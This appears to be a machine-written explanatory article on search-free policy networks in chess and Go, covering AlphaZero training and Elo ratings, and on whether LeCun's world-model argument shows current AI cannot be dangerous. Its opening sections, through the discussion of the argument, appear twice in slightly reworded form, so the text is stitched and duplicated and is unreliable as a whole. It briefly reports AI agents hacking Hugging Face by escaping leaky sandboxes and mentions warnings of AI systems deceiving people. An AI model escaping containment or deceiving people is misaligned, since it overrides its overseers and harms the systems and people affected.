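# Strong play without search: policy networks in chess, Go and video games

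## Policies, search and the question games can test

A policy network is a neural network that takes in a description of a situation, such as a chess position or the screen of a video game, and outputs a move or a probability for each possible move. Most of the famous game programs also search, which means that before moving they generate the positions that could follow, several moves ahead, and choose a move that leads to a good one. IBM's Deep Blue played chess this way, and Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two of today's strongest engines, still do. But a network can also play without search, choosing each move from the current position alone, and some play very well this way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such a chess network at Google DeepMind, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating against people in fast online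 games.

Networks that play without search offer an unusually clean test of whether an agent must foresee the effects of its actions to pursue a goal well. The answer matters outside games. It is natural to assume that such foresight is necessary, and some people infer from this that today's AI systems, which they believe lack it, cannot be dangerous.

### The basic terms, on one chess position

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and receiving rewards. A chess position can introduce it. White has a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a rook on d5. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on c2 and a knight on a5. (Letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side.) It is White's turn. White's rook can take the undefended knight, but Black's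 rook would then move to c1 and give checkmate, because the white king cannot get past its own pawns. The right move is rook to d8, which checkmates Black immediately in the same way.

The **state** is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, it includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, who may still castle and whether the position has occurred before. An **action** is a choice open to the agent, here any of White's 22 legal moves. A single move by one player is called a ply. The **reward** is a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. In chess, the agent gets no reward until the game ends, when the usual scoring gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

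Learning is difficult when the reward comes only at the end of a game, because a player who loses after forty moves does not know which move caused the loss. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes reinforcement learning as passing credit backward, so that if the agent rated a position highly and then lost, it lowers that estimate.

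A **policy** is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A **value** is a predicted outcome, either from state s (the state-value V(s)) or after taking action a in that state (the action-value Q(s, a)). Ruoss and colleagues express both as a win percentage. In the example, with good play afterwards, Q is 100 for rook to d8 and 0 for taking the knight. White can choose the best move, so V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), which is 100.

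A **world model** predicts how the state changes in response to an action. In the same conversation, LeCun summarizes it as "state, action, next state", which can be written as s′ = T(s, a). The rules of chess provide a perfect T, but they don't determine which reply the opponent will choose. In a video game, the agent usually has no rulebook to consult, so it must learn a model or act without one.

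Model-free learning uses no world model. The agent adjusts its policy or its values directly from experience. After enough losses to the mate on c1, a model-free learner lowers its estimate of capturing the knight in positions like this one, without having to represent the black rook's move. A model-based learner uses a world model to plan or to train, and could work out the mate from the rules the first time it came up. An agent can train with a model and then play without one, so these labels do not determine how a finished agent picks its moves.

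### Three ways to choose a move

The method that takes the least computation is to play the top move from a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output with a fixed amount of computation. Ruoss and colleagues built such a player by behavioural cloning, which meant training a network to reproduce the move that Stockfish preferred in each position. The network's output has 1,968 entries, one for every move that the notation can express, and the program plays the legal move with the highest probability. In the example, the network has to give rook to d8 the highest probability without the program ever generating the position after that move, because the program uses the rules only to exclude illegal moves.

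Another way is to score every legal move once and play the best. Ruoss and colleagues did this in two versions, which differ in how they use the rules. In the action-value version the network receives the current position together with a candidate move and returns an estimate of Q. The program runs it 22 times in the example and creates no new position. In the state-value version the program uses the rules to make each of the 22 moves, shows the network each resulting position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent:

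chosen move = the a that minimises V(T(s, a)).

This is a look one ply ahead with a perfect world model, and a purist could call it a very shallow search. Ruoss and colleagues count it as searchless, since the program generates nothing beyond its own move. After the capture on a5, for instance, the network receives a position with Black to play and must recognise from its features that White is lost. The program never tries the rook on c1. (Whether something inside the network represents that reply is a separate matter, and some networks have learned to look ahead in this sense.)

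The third way is test-time search. The program generates replies, and replies to those, evaluates the positions where it stops, and uses the results to compare the moves available now. It would try rook to c1 after the capture, find checkmate, and mark the capture as losing. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, so the number of continuations grows quickly, from about 900 after two plies to about 810,000 after four. As LeCun tells Manyika, an engine therefore needs one component to propose branches worth exploring and another to evaluate them. Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Leela Chess Zero and DeepMind's AlphaZero, on which it was based, use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations guided by a network's move probabilities and values. AlphaZero's network also learned from the results of that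 search during training.

Unlike the other methods, search can use extra time to examine more positions. A single forward pass takes the same amount of computation whether the position is trivial or very complicated.

### What an Elo rating measures

Claims about strength at chess and Go mostly come as Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

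expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player should score 1/1.56, or 64%. In a hundred games that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, about 91%, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, about 99%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. Very large gaps are hard to measure by direct play because, at a gap of 800, the weaker player scores about one point in a hundred games.

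The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool leaves every prediction the same. A rating therefore measures a player's strength only relative to the others in that pool.

The DeepMind network's rating on the website Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess, was 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots. Within one pool of players, a gap of 596 points would mean an expected score of about 97% for the higher-rated player, so the two ratings can't both be taken at face value. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. Humans resign hopeless positions, while bots play on and give the network time to spoil a win. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

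Comparisons across rating lists are also unreliable. The network's 2895 is above 2882, the highest classical rating the international chess federation has given a human, but the federation rates a different pool of players in slower games. Engine lists rate yet another pool. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. Those two ratings come from the same pool, so the formula applies to them, and it predicts a score of about 77% for Stockfish. The difference between either rating and the network's 2895 would be meaningless.

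### The argument from missing world models

Search-free play is of wider interest because of an argument that current AI systems will not be dangerous agents. According to this argument, an agent cannot competently pursue goals unless it can predict the consequences of its actions, and current AI systems cannot make such predictions.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the most prominent person to hold both premises. He also has a stake in them, because his company, AMI Labs, is building systems around world models. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the technical background, including the example of a car taking a bend. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of trials to learn that going too fast makes the car skid, whereas a person with a rough grasp of physics can predict the skid and slow down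 the first time.

LeCun's later statements are blunter. In an interview by Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, he says that a system meant to act intelligently "has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions" and that large language models are "completely incapable of doing this". At Brown University in April 2026, he said the same of almost all current "agentic" systems, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world. In his slides for the lecture, LeCun (2026), *World Models*, he sorts agents into two kinds. The first kind, in which he includes agents built on language models, maps a state straight to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". The second uses a world model to search for actions.

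It is harder to find LeCun drawing a conclusion about safety from this in his own words. The Decoder, a news site, reports from a debate that he thinks language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan, but this is the reporter's paraphrase. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to a Korean report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

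According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun added that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", which fits the argument badly. He seems right, since an agent with access to real machinery can do plenty of harm by blundering. The conclusion can therefore cover only the danger from an agent that skilfully pursues a goal against people's wishes.

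Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about a run of incidents that included OpenAI agents hacking the company Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, rather than missing world models. His explanation seems to grant the agents a fair amount of competence.

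### The premise that game players test

Programs that play games without search can test whether competence requires it. Games suit this test because the goal is unambiguous, the opponent resists, and the score measures how well the agent did. The experimenter can also inspect the program to confirm that it generates no future positions except, at most, those reached by its own next move. If it still plays strongly, competence in that game does not require generating and evaluating possible futures at the moment of choice.

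What the premise about competence requires depends on the meaning of "predict". A value is a prediction, since it estimates who will win. If that is enough, the premise is consistent with any result from a value network, but only because its requirement is very weak, and a language model might also meet it without searching. LeCun's definition of a world model is stricter because it requires predicting the next state. A behavioural-cloning network outputs a move and an action-value network outputs a score, but neither outputs the resulting position.

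LeCun's own 2022 proposal allows for skilled agents that act without search. It describes two modes of acting. In Mode-2, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the resulting states, adds up their cost, and revises the sequence to lower it. It then carries out only the first action or first few before planning again. In Mode-1, a policy goes directly from state to action. The agent trains this policy by planning in Mode-2, then adjusting the policy to bring its output closer to the planned action, until the skill is "compiled" into the policy and careful planning is no longer necessary.

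The DeepMind chess network has much the same history, with Stockfish as the planner. Its largest training set held 15.3 billion action-values, which took Stockfish the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single thread to compute. A defender of the premise can therefore reply that the prediction happened earlier, in Stockfish's search. This reply changes the premise from a claim about how a competent agent acts to a claim about where its competence came from. A strong search-free player does not refute the second claim if search produced its training data.

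There is also a narrower version of the premise, and I suspect it is closer to what LeCun means.

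## Policies, search and the question games can test

A policy network is a neural network that takes a description of a situation, such as a chess position or the screen of a video game, and outputs a move or a probability for each possible move. Most of the famous game programs also search. Before moving, they generate the positions that could come next, then the positions that could follow those, and choose the move that leads to a good position. IBM's Deep Blue played chess this way, and Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two of today's strongest engines, still do. A network can also play without search, choosing each move from the current position alone, and some networks play very well this way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network at Google DeepMind, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating against people in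 fast online games.

Networks that play without search offer an unusually clean test of whether an agent must foresee the effects of its actions to pursue a goal well. The question matters outside games because it is natural to assume that such foresight is necessary, and some people infer from this that today's AI systems, which they believe lack it, cannot be dangerous.

### The basic terms, on one chess position

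The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and receiving rewards. One chess position is enough to introduce it. White has a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a rook on d5. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on c2 and a knight on a5. (Letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side.) It is White's turn. The right move is rook to d8, which is checkmate because the black king cannot get past its own pawns. White's rook could instead take the undefended knight, but Black's rook would then move to c1 and checkmate White in the same way.

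The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In chess it includes the position in the diagram, whose turn it is, who may still castle and whether the position has occurred before. An action is a choice open to the agent, here any of White's 22 legal moves. A single move by one player is called a ply. The reward is a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. In chess there is no reward until the game ends, when the usual scoring is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

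Such a late reward makes learning difficult, because a player who loses after forty moves does not know which move was to blame. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes reinforcement learning as passing credit backward, so that if the agent rated a position highly and then lost, the loss lowers that estimate.

A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A value is a predicted outcome. The state-value V(s) is the expected outcome from state s, and the action-value Q(s, a) is the expected outcome after taking action a in that state. Ruoss and colleagues express both as win percentages. In the example, assuming good play afterwards, Q is 100 for rook to d8 and 0 for taking the knight. V is 100 because White can choose the best move, so V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

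A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, written s′ = T(s, a). LeCun's shorthand for it in the same conversation is "state, action, next state". The rules of chess provide a perfect T, though they don't determine which reply the opponent will choose. A video game usually gives the agent no rules to consult, so the agent must learn a model or play without one.

A model-free learner adjusts its policy or values directly from experience, without a world model. After enough defeats by mate on c1, it rates taking the knight lower in positions like this one, and it never needs to represent the black rook's move. A model-based learner uses a world model to plan or to train, and could work out the mate from the rules the first time it came up. An agent can train with a model and then play without one, so these labels do not determine how a finished agent picks its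 moves.

### Three ways to choose a move

The way to choose a move that takes the least computation is to use the top move of a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output with a fixed amount of computation. Ruoss and colleagues built one such player by behavioural cloning, training a network to reproduce the move that Stockfish preferred in each position. Its output has 1,968 entries, one for every move that the notation can express, and the program plays the legal move with the highest probability. In the example, the network has to give rook to d8 the highest probability of any legal move, but the program never generates the resulting position and uses the rules only to exclude illegal moves.

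Another way is to score every legal move once and play the best. Ruoss and colleagues did this in two versions, which differ in how they use the rules. In the action-value version the network receives the current position together with a candidate move and returns an estimate of Q. The program runs it 22 times in the example and creates no new position. In the state-value version the program uses the rules to make each of the 22 moves, shows the network each resulting position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent:

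chosen move = the a that minimises V(T(s, a)).

This is a look one ply ahead with a perfect world model, and a purist could call it a very shallow search. Ruoss and colleagues count it as searchless, since the program generates nothing beyond its own move. After the capture on a5, for instance, the network receives a position with Black to play and must recognise from its features that White is lost. The program never tries the rook on c1. (Whether something inside the network represents that reply is a separate matter, and some networks have learned to look ahead in this sense.)

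A program that uses test-time search generates replies to its possible moves, and replies to those, then evaluates the positions where it stops and uses the results to judge the moves available now. It would try rook to c1 after the capture, find checkmate, and mark the capture as losing. This is difficult because the number of continuations grows quickly. Chess positions have roughly 30 legal moves on average, so two plies give about 900 continuations and four plies about 810,000. LeCun explains to Manyika that an engine therefore needs one component to propose branches worth exploring and another to evaluate them. Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which builds on it, use Monte Carlo tree search, in which a network's move probabilities and values guide which continuations the program explores.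 AlphaZero's network also learned from the results of that search during training.

Unlike the other methods, search can use extra time to examine more positions. A single forward pass takes the same amount of computation in a trivial position as in a very complicated one.

### What an Elo rating measures

Claims about strength at chess and Go mostly come as Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

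expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 100 points, the stronger player should score 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), which is about 1/1.56, or 64%. In a hundred games that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, about 91%, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, about 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. At 800 points the weaker player scores about one point in a hundred games, so very large gaps are hard to measure by direct play.

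The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating in a pool changes none of the predictions. A rating therefore measures a player's strength only relative to others in the same pool.

The DeepMind network's rating depended heavily on its opponents. It was rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots in blitz, a fast form of chess, on the website Lichess. Within one pool, a gap of 596 points would give the higher-rated player an expected score of about 97%, so the two ratings cannot both be taken at face value. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. Humans resign hopeless positions, while bots play on and give the network time to spoil a win. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. And bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

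Comparing ratings across lists is no safer. The network's 2895 is above 2882, the highest classical rating the international chess federation has ever given a human, but the federation rates a different pool of players in slower games. Engine lists rate yet another pool. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. Applying the formula to those two ratings gives Stockfish an expected score of about 77%, but the difference between either rating and the network's 2895 is meaningless.

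### The argument from missing world models

Search-free play is of wider interest because it is relevant to an argument that current AI systems will not be dangerous agents. According to this argument, an agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions cannot competently pursue goals, and current AI systems cannot make such predictions.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds both premises. He also has a stake in them because his company, AMI Labs, is building systems around world models. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, gives the technical background and includes the example of a car taking a bend. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of trials to learn that going too fast is dangerous, whereas a person with a rough grasp of physics can predict the skid and slow down the first time.

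LeCun's later statements are blunter. In an interview by Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, he says that a system meant to act intelligently "has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions" and that large language models are "completely incapable of doing this". In an April 2026 lecture he said much the same of almost all current "agentic" systems, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In his slides for the lecture, LeCun (2026), *World Models*, he divides agents into two kinds. The first, in which he includes agents built on language models, maps a state straight to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". The second uses a world model to search for actions.

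Direct quotations in which LeCun draws a conclusion about safety from this are harder to find. The Decoder, a news site, reports on a debate and paraphrases his view that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. In Seoul in October 2026 he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to a Korean report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

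Other remarks fit the argument badly. In the lecture that Brown University reported, LeCun added that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". That seems right, since an agent with access to real machinery can do plenty of harm by mistake. The conclusion can therefore cover only the danger from an agent that skilfully pursues a goal against people's wishes.

LeCun had a different explanation for a run of incidents in 2026 that included OpenAI agents hacking the company Hugging Face. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He did not appeal to missing world models, and he seems to grant the agents a fair amount of competence.

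### The premise that game players test

Search-free game programs can be used to test the premise that competence requires generating and evaluating long lines of play at the moment of choice. Games suit this test because the goal is unambiguous, the opponent resists, and the score shows how well the agent did. The experimenter can also inspect the program to confirm that it generates no future positions beyond, at most, the result of its own next move. If it still plays strongly, competence in that game does not require such search.

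The premise depends on what counts as prediction. A value is a prediction because it estimates who will win. If that is enough, no result from a value network can refute the premise, but only because the requirement is so weak that a language model might also meet it without searching. LeCun's definition of a world model is stricter because it requires predicting the next state. A behavioural-cloning network outputs a move and an action-value network outputs a score, so neither outputs a position.

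LeCun's own proposal allows for skilled agents of this kind. His 2022 paper describes two modes of acting. In Mode-2, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the resulting states, adds up their cost, and revises the sequence to lower it. It then carries out only the first action or first few before planning again. In Mode-1, a policy goes directly from state to action. The agent trains this policy by planning in Mode-2, then adjusting the policy to bring its output closer to the planned action, until the skill is "compiled" into the policy and careful planning is no longer necessary.

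The DeepMind chess network was trained in much the same way, with Stockfish as the planner. Its largest training set held 15.3 billion action-values, which would take about 8,864 days of engine time to compute without parallelism. A defender of the premise can therefore reply that the prediction took place earlier, in Stockfish's search. This reply changes the premise from a claim about how a competent agent acts to a claim about where its competence came from. A strong search-free player does not refute the new claim if search produced its training data.

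LeCun's main concern may be closer to a narrower version of the premise, that explicit prediction matters most in situations unlike those a system has experienced. His 2026 slides define intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, and he complains to Manyika that developers must train a language model for every situation it may meet. Chess tests part of this premise. Almost every new game reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memory alone is not enough, but the rules and the goal never change.

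Chess results cannot test the premise about what current AI systems lack. How a network picks a rook move is not evidence of whether a language model can predict what a command will do to a computer, let alone whether the model is dangerous. Gamble reports that LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. LeCun also acknowledges to Manyika that some systems now produce many candidate answers and select among them, which he counts as search. Adam Brown, the Google physicist on the other side of the debate in The Decoder, pointed to Olympiad problems that models had solved even though the problems were not in their training data. He also warned of AI systems that develop their own goals and deceive people.

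## How AlphaZero-style training produces strong raw networks in Go

For a long time, Go seemed a poor candidate for play without search. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and a typical position has about 250 legal moves, several times as many as in chess. One extra stone can decide whether a large group survives, so two positions that look almost the same may have opposite winners. According to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), many researchers had concluded that a program could not learn to judge such positions directly. The best programs of the time instead used an early form of Monte Carlo tree search. They played out thousands of quick, partly random games, known as rollouts, and favoured the moves that won most often.

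### Networks trained on human games

In December 2014 two groups showed that a network could play respectable Go from the current position alone. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained eight-layer networks to predict an expert's next move. The networks predicted 41% of moves correctly in professional games and 44% in games from the online server KGS. They won 85 to 91% of their games against GNU Go, an older search program, and 12 to 14% against Fuego, a stronger one that used rollouts. Clark and Storkey estimated the networks' rank at about 4 or 5 kyu, a middling amateur level that normally takes a person years of study. This strength wasn't obvious from the prediction accuracy, because more than half of the networks' moves would differ from the expert's, and a few terrible moves can lose a game. Play between imperfect opponents also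 leads to positions that expert games rarely contain.

Maddison and colleagues trained a twelve-layer network that predicted 55% of expert moves. It won 97% of games against GNU Go. Against Pachi, one of the best rollout programs, it won 47% when Pachi had 10,000 rollouts per move and 11% when Pachi had 100,000. Accuracy mattered a great deal. A three-layer network that predicted 37.5% of expert moves won only 3% of its games against GNU Go. Adding a tree search of 100,000 rollouts per move still improved the twelve-layer network, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

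AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that later defeated the champion Lee Sedol, began with a similar network. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the network was trained first on human moves and then by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. Both sides drew their moves directly from their networks' probabilities. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The improved network beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

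That result is unusual for a strong search-free player because the reinforcement learning used no tree search. The network still drew on look-ahead in other ways. The people whose games it first learned from had presumably read ahead, and one of its inputs marked whether a ladder, a long forced chase across the board, would succeed.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and used search during training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights and gave the program only the rules. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher. AlphaZero later applied essentially the same training method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

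The network takes in the board and its recent history, s, and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s).

The vector p assigns a probability to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. The number v predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of continuations. At every position s along the way it takes the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

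U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

This is the PUCT rule. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. The sum runs over all moves b from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. U is a bonus for moves the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as more simulations try a move, so the choice depends more and more on Q.

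When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program runs the network on it once. The network's move probabilities become the P values for the moves from that position. The program then works back up the path, adding one visit to each move and using the value v to update its Q. It reverses the sign of v at every ply because a good position for one player is bad for the other. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts, so every evaluation in the search comes from the network, except those of finished games.

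After the last simulation the program turns the visit counts into search probabilities:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s, b)^(1/τ).

For the first 30 moves of a game, τ is 1, and the program picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count. After that, τ is close to 0, so the program in effect plays the most visited move. To keep the games varied, the program also mixes random noise into the P values at the current position, with a weight of one quarter.

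Once the game is over, each stored position gets a result z, which is 1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term trains the network's value estimate towards the actual result of the game. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search probabilities. The last, with k = 0.0001, discourages large weights to help prevent overfitting. A new version of the network replaced the current best in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against it, with both using search. The cycle then repeated. The longer of two training runs took 40 days and produced 29 million games.

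### An example with three moves

Suppose that the network sees three reasonable moves and gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. A captures some stones, but the opponent has a strong reply. After 100 simulations with c = 1.5, the search might look like this (the numbers are invented, but they obey the rule):

| Move | P | Visits N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 16 | −0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
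| B | 0.30 | 81 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

For A, the bonus is 1.5 × 0.60 × √100 / 17, or 0.53. Most of the early simulations went to A because of its high P. As they reached the strong reply, A's average fell and B received most of the visits. The next simulation will go to B, but its score is only slightly higher, so A will soon be visited again.

With τ = 1, the training target for this position is 0.16 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.03 for C. The policy term of the loss is 1.13 with the network's current probabilities and would be 0.57 if they matched the target. Training therefore makes B more probable and A much less probable. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises v.

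When the search finds a reply that rules out move A and so prefers move B, the training target records how the search divided its visits, but not that reply. The network has to find features of the current board that make B preferable, and those features may also help in positions that no search has examined. LeCun's 2022 proposal for "compiling" a planner's choices into a policy describes much the same process.

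### Why search improves the policy

The training loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network that guides it. The network has to judge a move from the current board, whereas the search also evaluates positions several moves later, after any captures, when the move's consequences are easier to see. If the search reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the exact result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore call the search a policy improvement operator. Training moves the network towards the improved policy, so the next search starts from better probabilities and values, and its results become the next training target. This is a version of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

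At first the network's values are noise, but the results of finished games are correct from the start of training. The network can learn from these results to judge positions near the end of a game, where the result is almost settled. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then benefit from those judgements.

AlphaZero-style training does not guarantee that the network improves at every step. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes one such run in chess where the network got worse. Braun had left late-game positions out of the training data and searched them only shallowly, to stop exceptionally long endings from filling the data with noisy positions. The network became bad at converting winning positions, so more games hit the length limit without a result. The program labelled those games with estimates from the same shallow searches, which made the network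 even worse. At the worst point, about 30% of games hit the limit. The network recovered after Braun restored full searches in the endgame and changed several other settings.

The training loop also produces a network that plays differently from one trained to imitate human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught network was the stronger player when both used search.

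### The raw network's rating

To test how well the finished network played without search, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered it in a tournament as a separate player that always chose its most probable move. Every other program had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
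| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, 5–0 in 2015, ran a tree search across 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's raw network rated only 89 Elo points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of 37% against it. By that measure, a single forward pass was close to professional strength, although no professional played against the raw network. The human-trained network in the first AlphaGo had rated 1,517 without search, on a scale that the later tournament largely kept. Self-play doesn't explain the whole difference between the two networks, because AlphaGo Zero's was also much deeper and better designed.

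The raw network is rated 2,130 Elo points below the full system. The Elo formula gives it an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)), or about one win in 200,000 games.

That figure is an extrapolation, since the two never played anything like 200,000 games. The rating program estimated the gap from results among players of intermediate strength, so the figure is accurate only if the Elo formula holds far outside the range where it has been checked. The formula does well where a direct check exists. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero should score 87% against AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11. But when the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, the result showed only that the gap was more than about 600 Elo points, with 95% confidence.

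Rating closely related programs against each other can also inflate the gaps between them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating ratings because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Go programs can violate this assumption badly, as later attacks on KataGo showed. The 2,130-point gap is therefore safest to read as evidence that search made an enormous difference.

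### KataGo without search

KataGo, an open-source program trained by a refined version of the same loop, provides a second estimate. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of KataGo's network without search in two ways.

The first evidence came from the Go server KGS, where people had played against search-free KataGo bots. The bots placed 31st, 32nd and 35th there, among players ranked between 6th and 78th in Europe, so Wang and colleagues estimated that the network was roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. The project's website, hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR AI, makes the stronger claim of "top-100 European professional" on its page *Pass attack*. KGS ranks are also weak evidence, because people concentrate less there than in tournaments, some may cheat with AI, and they can play a bot repeatedly until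 they find its weaknesses.

The other estimate used a chain of comparisons between programs, starting with ELF OpenGo, which had used a very large search to win all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. In one of the comparisons, the latest KataGo network, without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo that ran 1,600 simulations per move. The resulting estimate was about 2,738 on a public list of professional ratings, the level of a weak professional. Several steps are uncertain, including the 90% assumption, since 20 straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate of only 83 or 84%. Still, the two methods share few assumptions and give similar results, which are also consistent with the AlphaGo Zero figure.

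A little search made KataGo much stronger. With eight simulations per move, its rating rose about 325 points, enough to place it in the world's top 500. With 512, the gain was about 1,762 points, which put it more than 600 points above the best human. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of simulations added roughly the same number of points.

### How strength grows with search

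Braun's chess engine shows the same dependence over a wider range. Braun trained its small network from scratch in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, for $43 in rental costs, and then measured the finished engine against restricted versions of Stockfish 13:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
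| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches raised the engine's rating about as much as the next 99,900. The exact gains are uncertain because each rating comes from a 100-game match and has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. At the two largest search budgets, the engine also explored several lines in parallel, which can make a search less efficient and may partly explain why the gains flattened.

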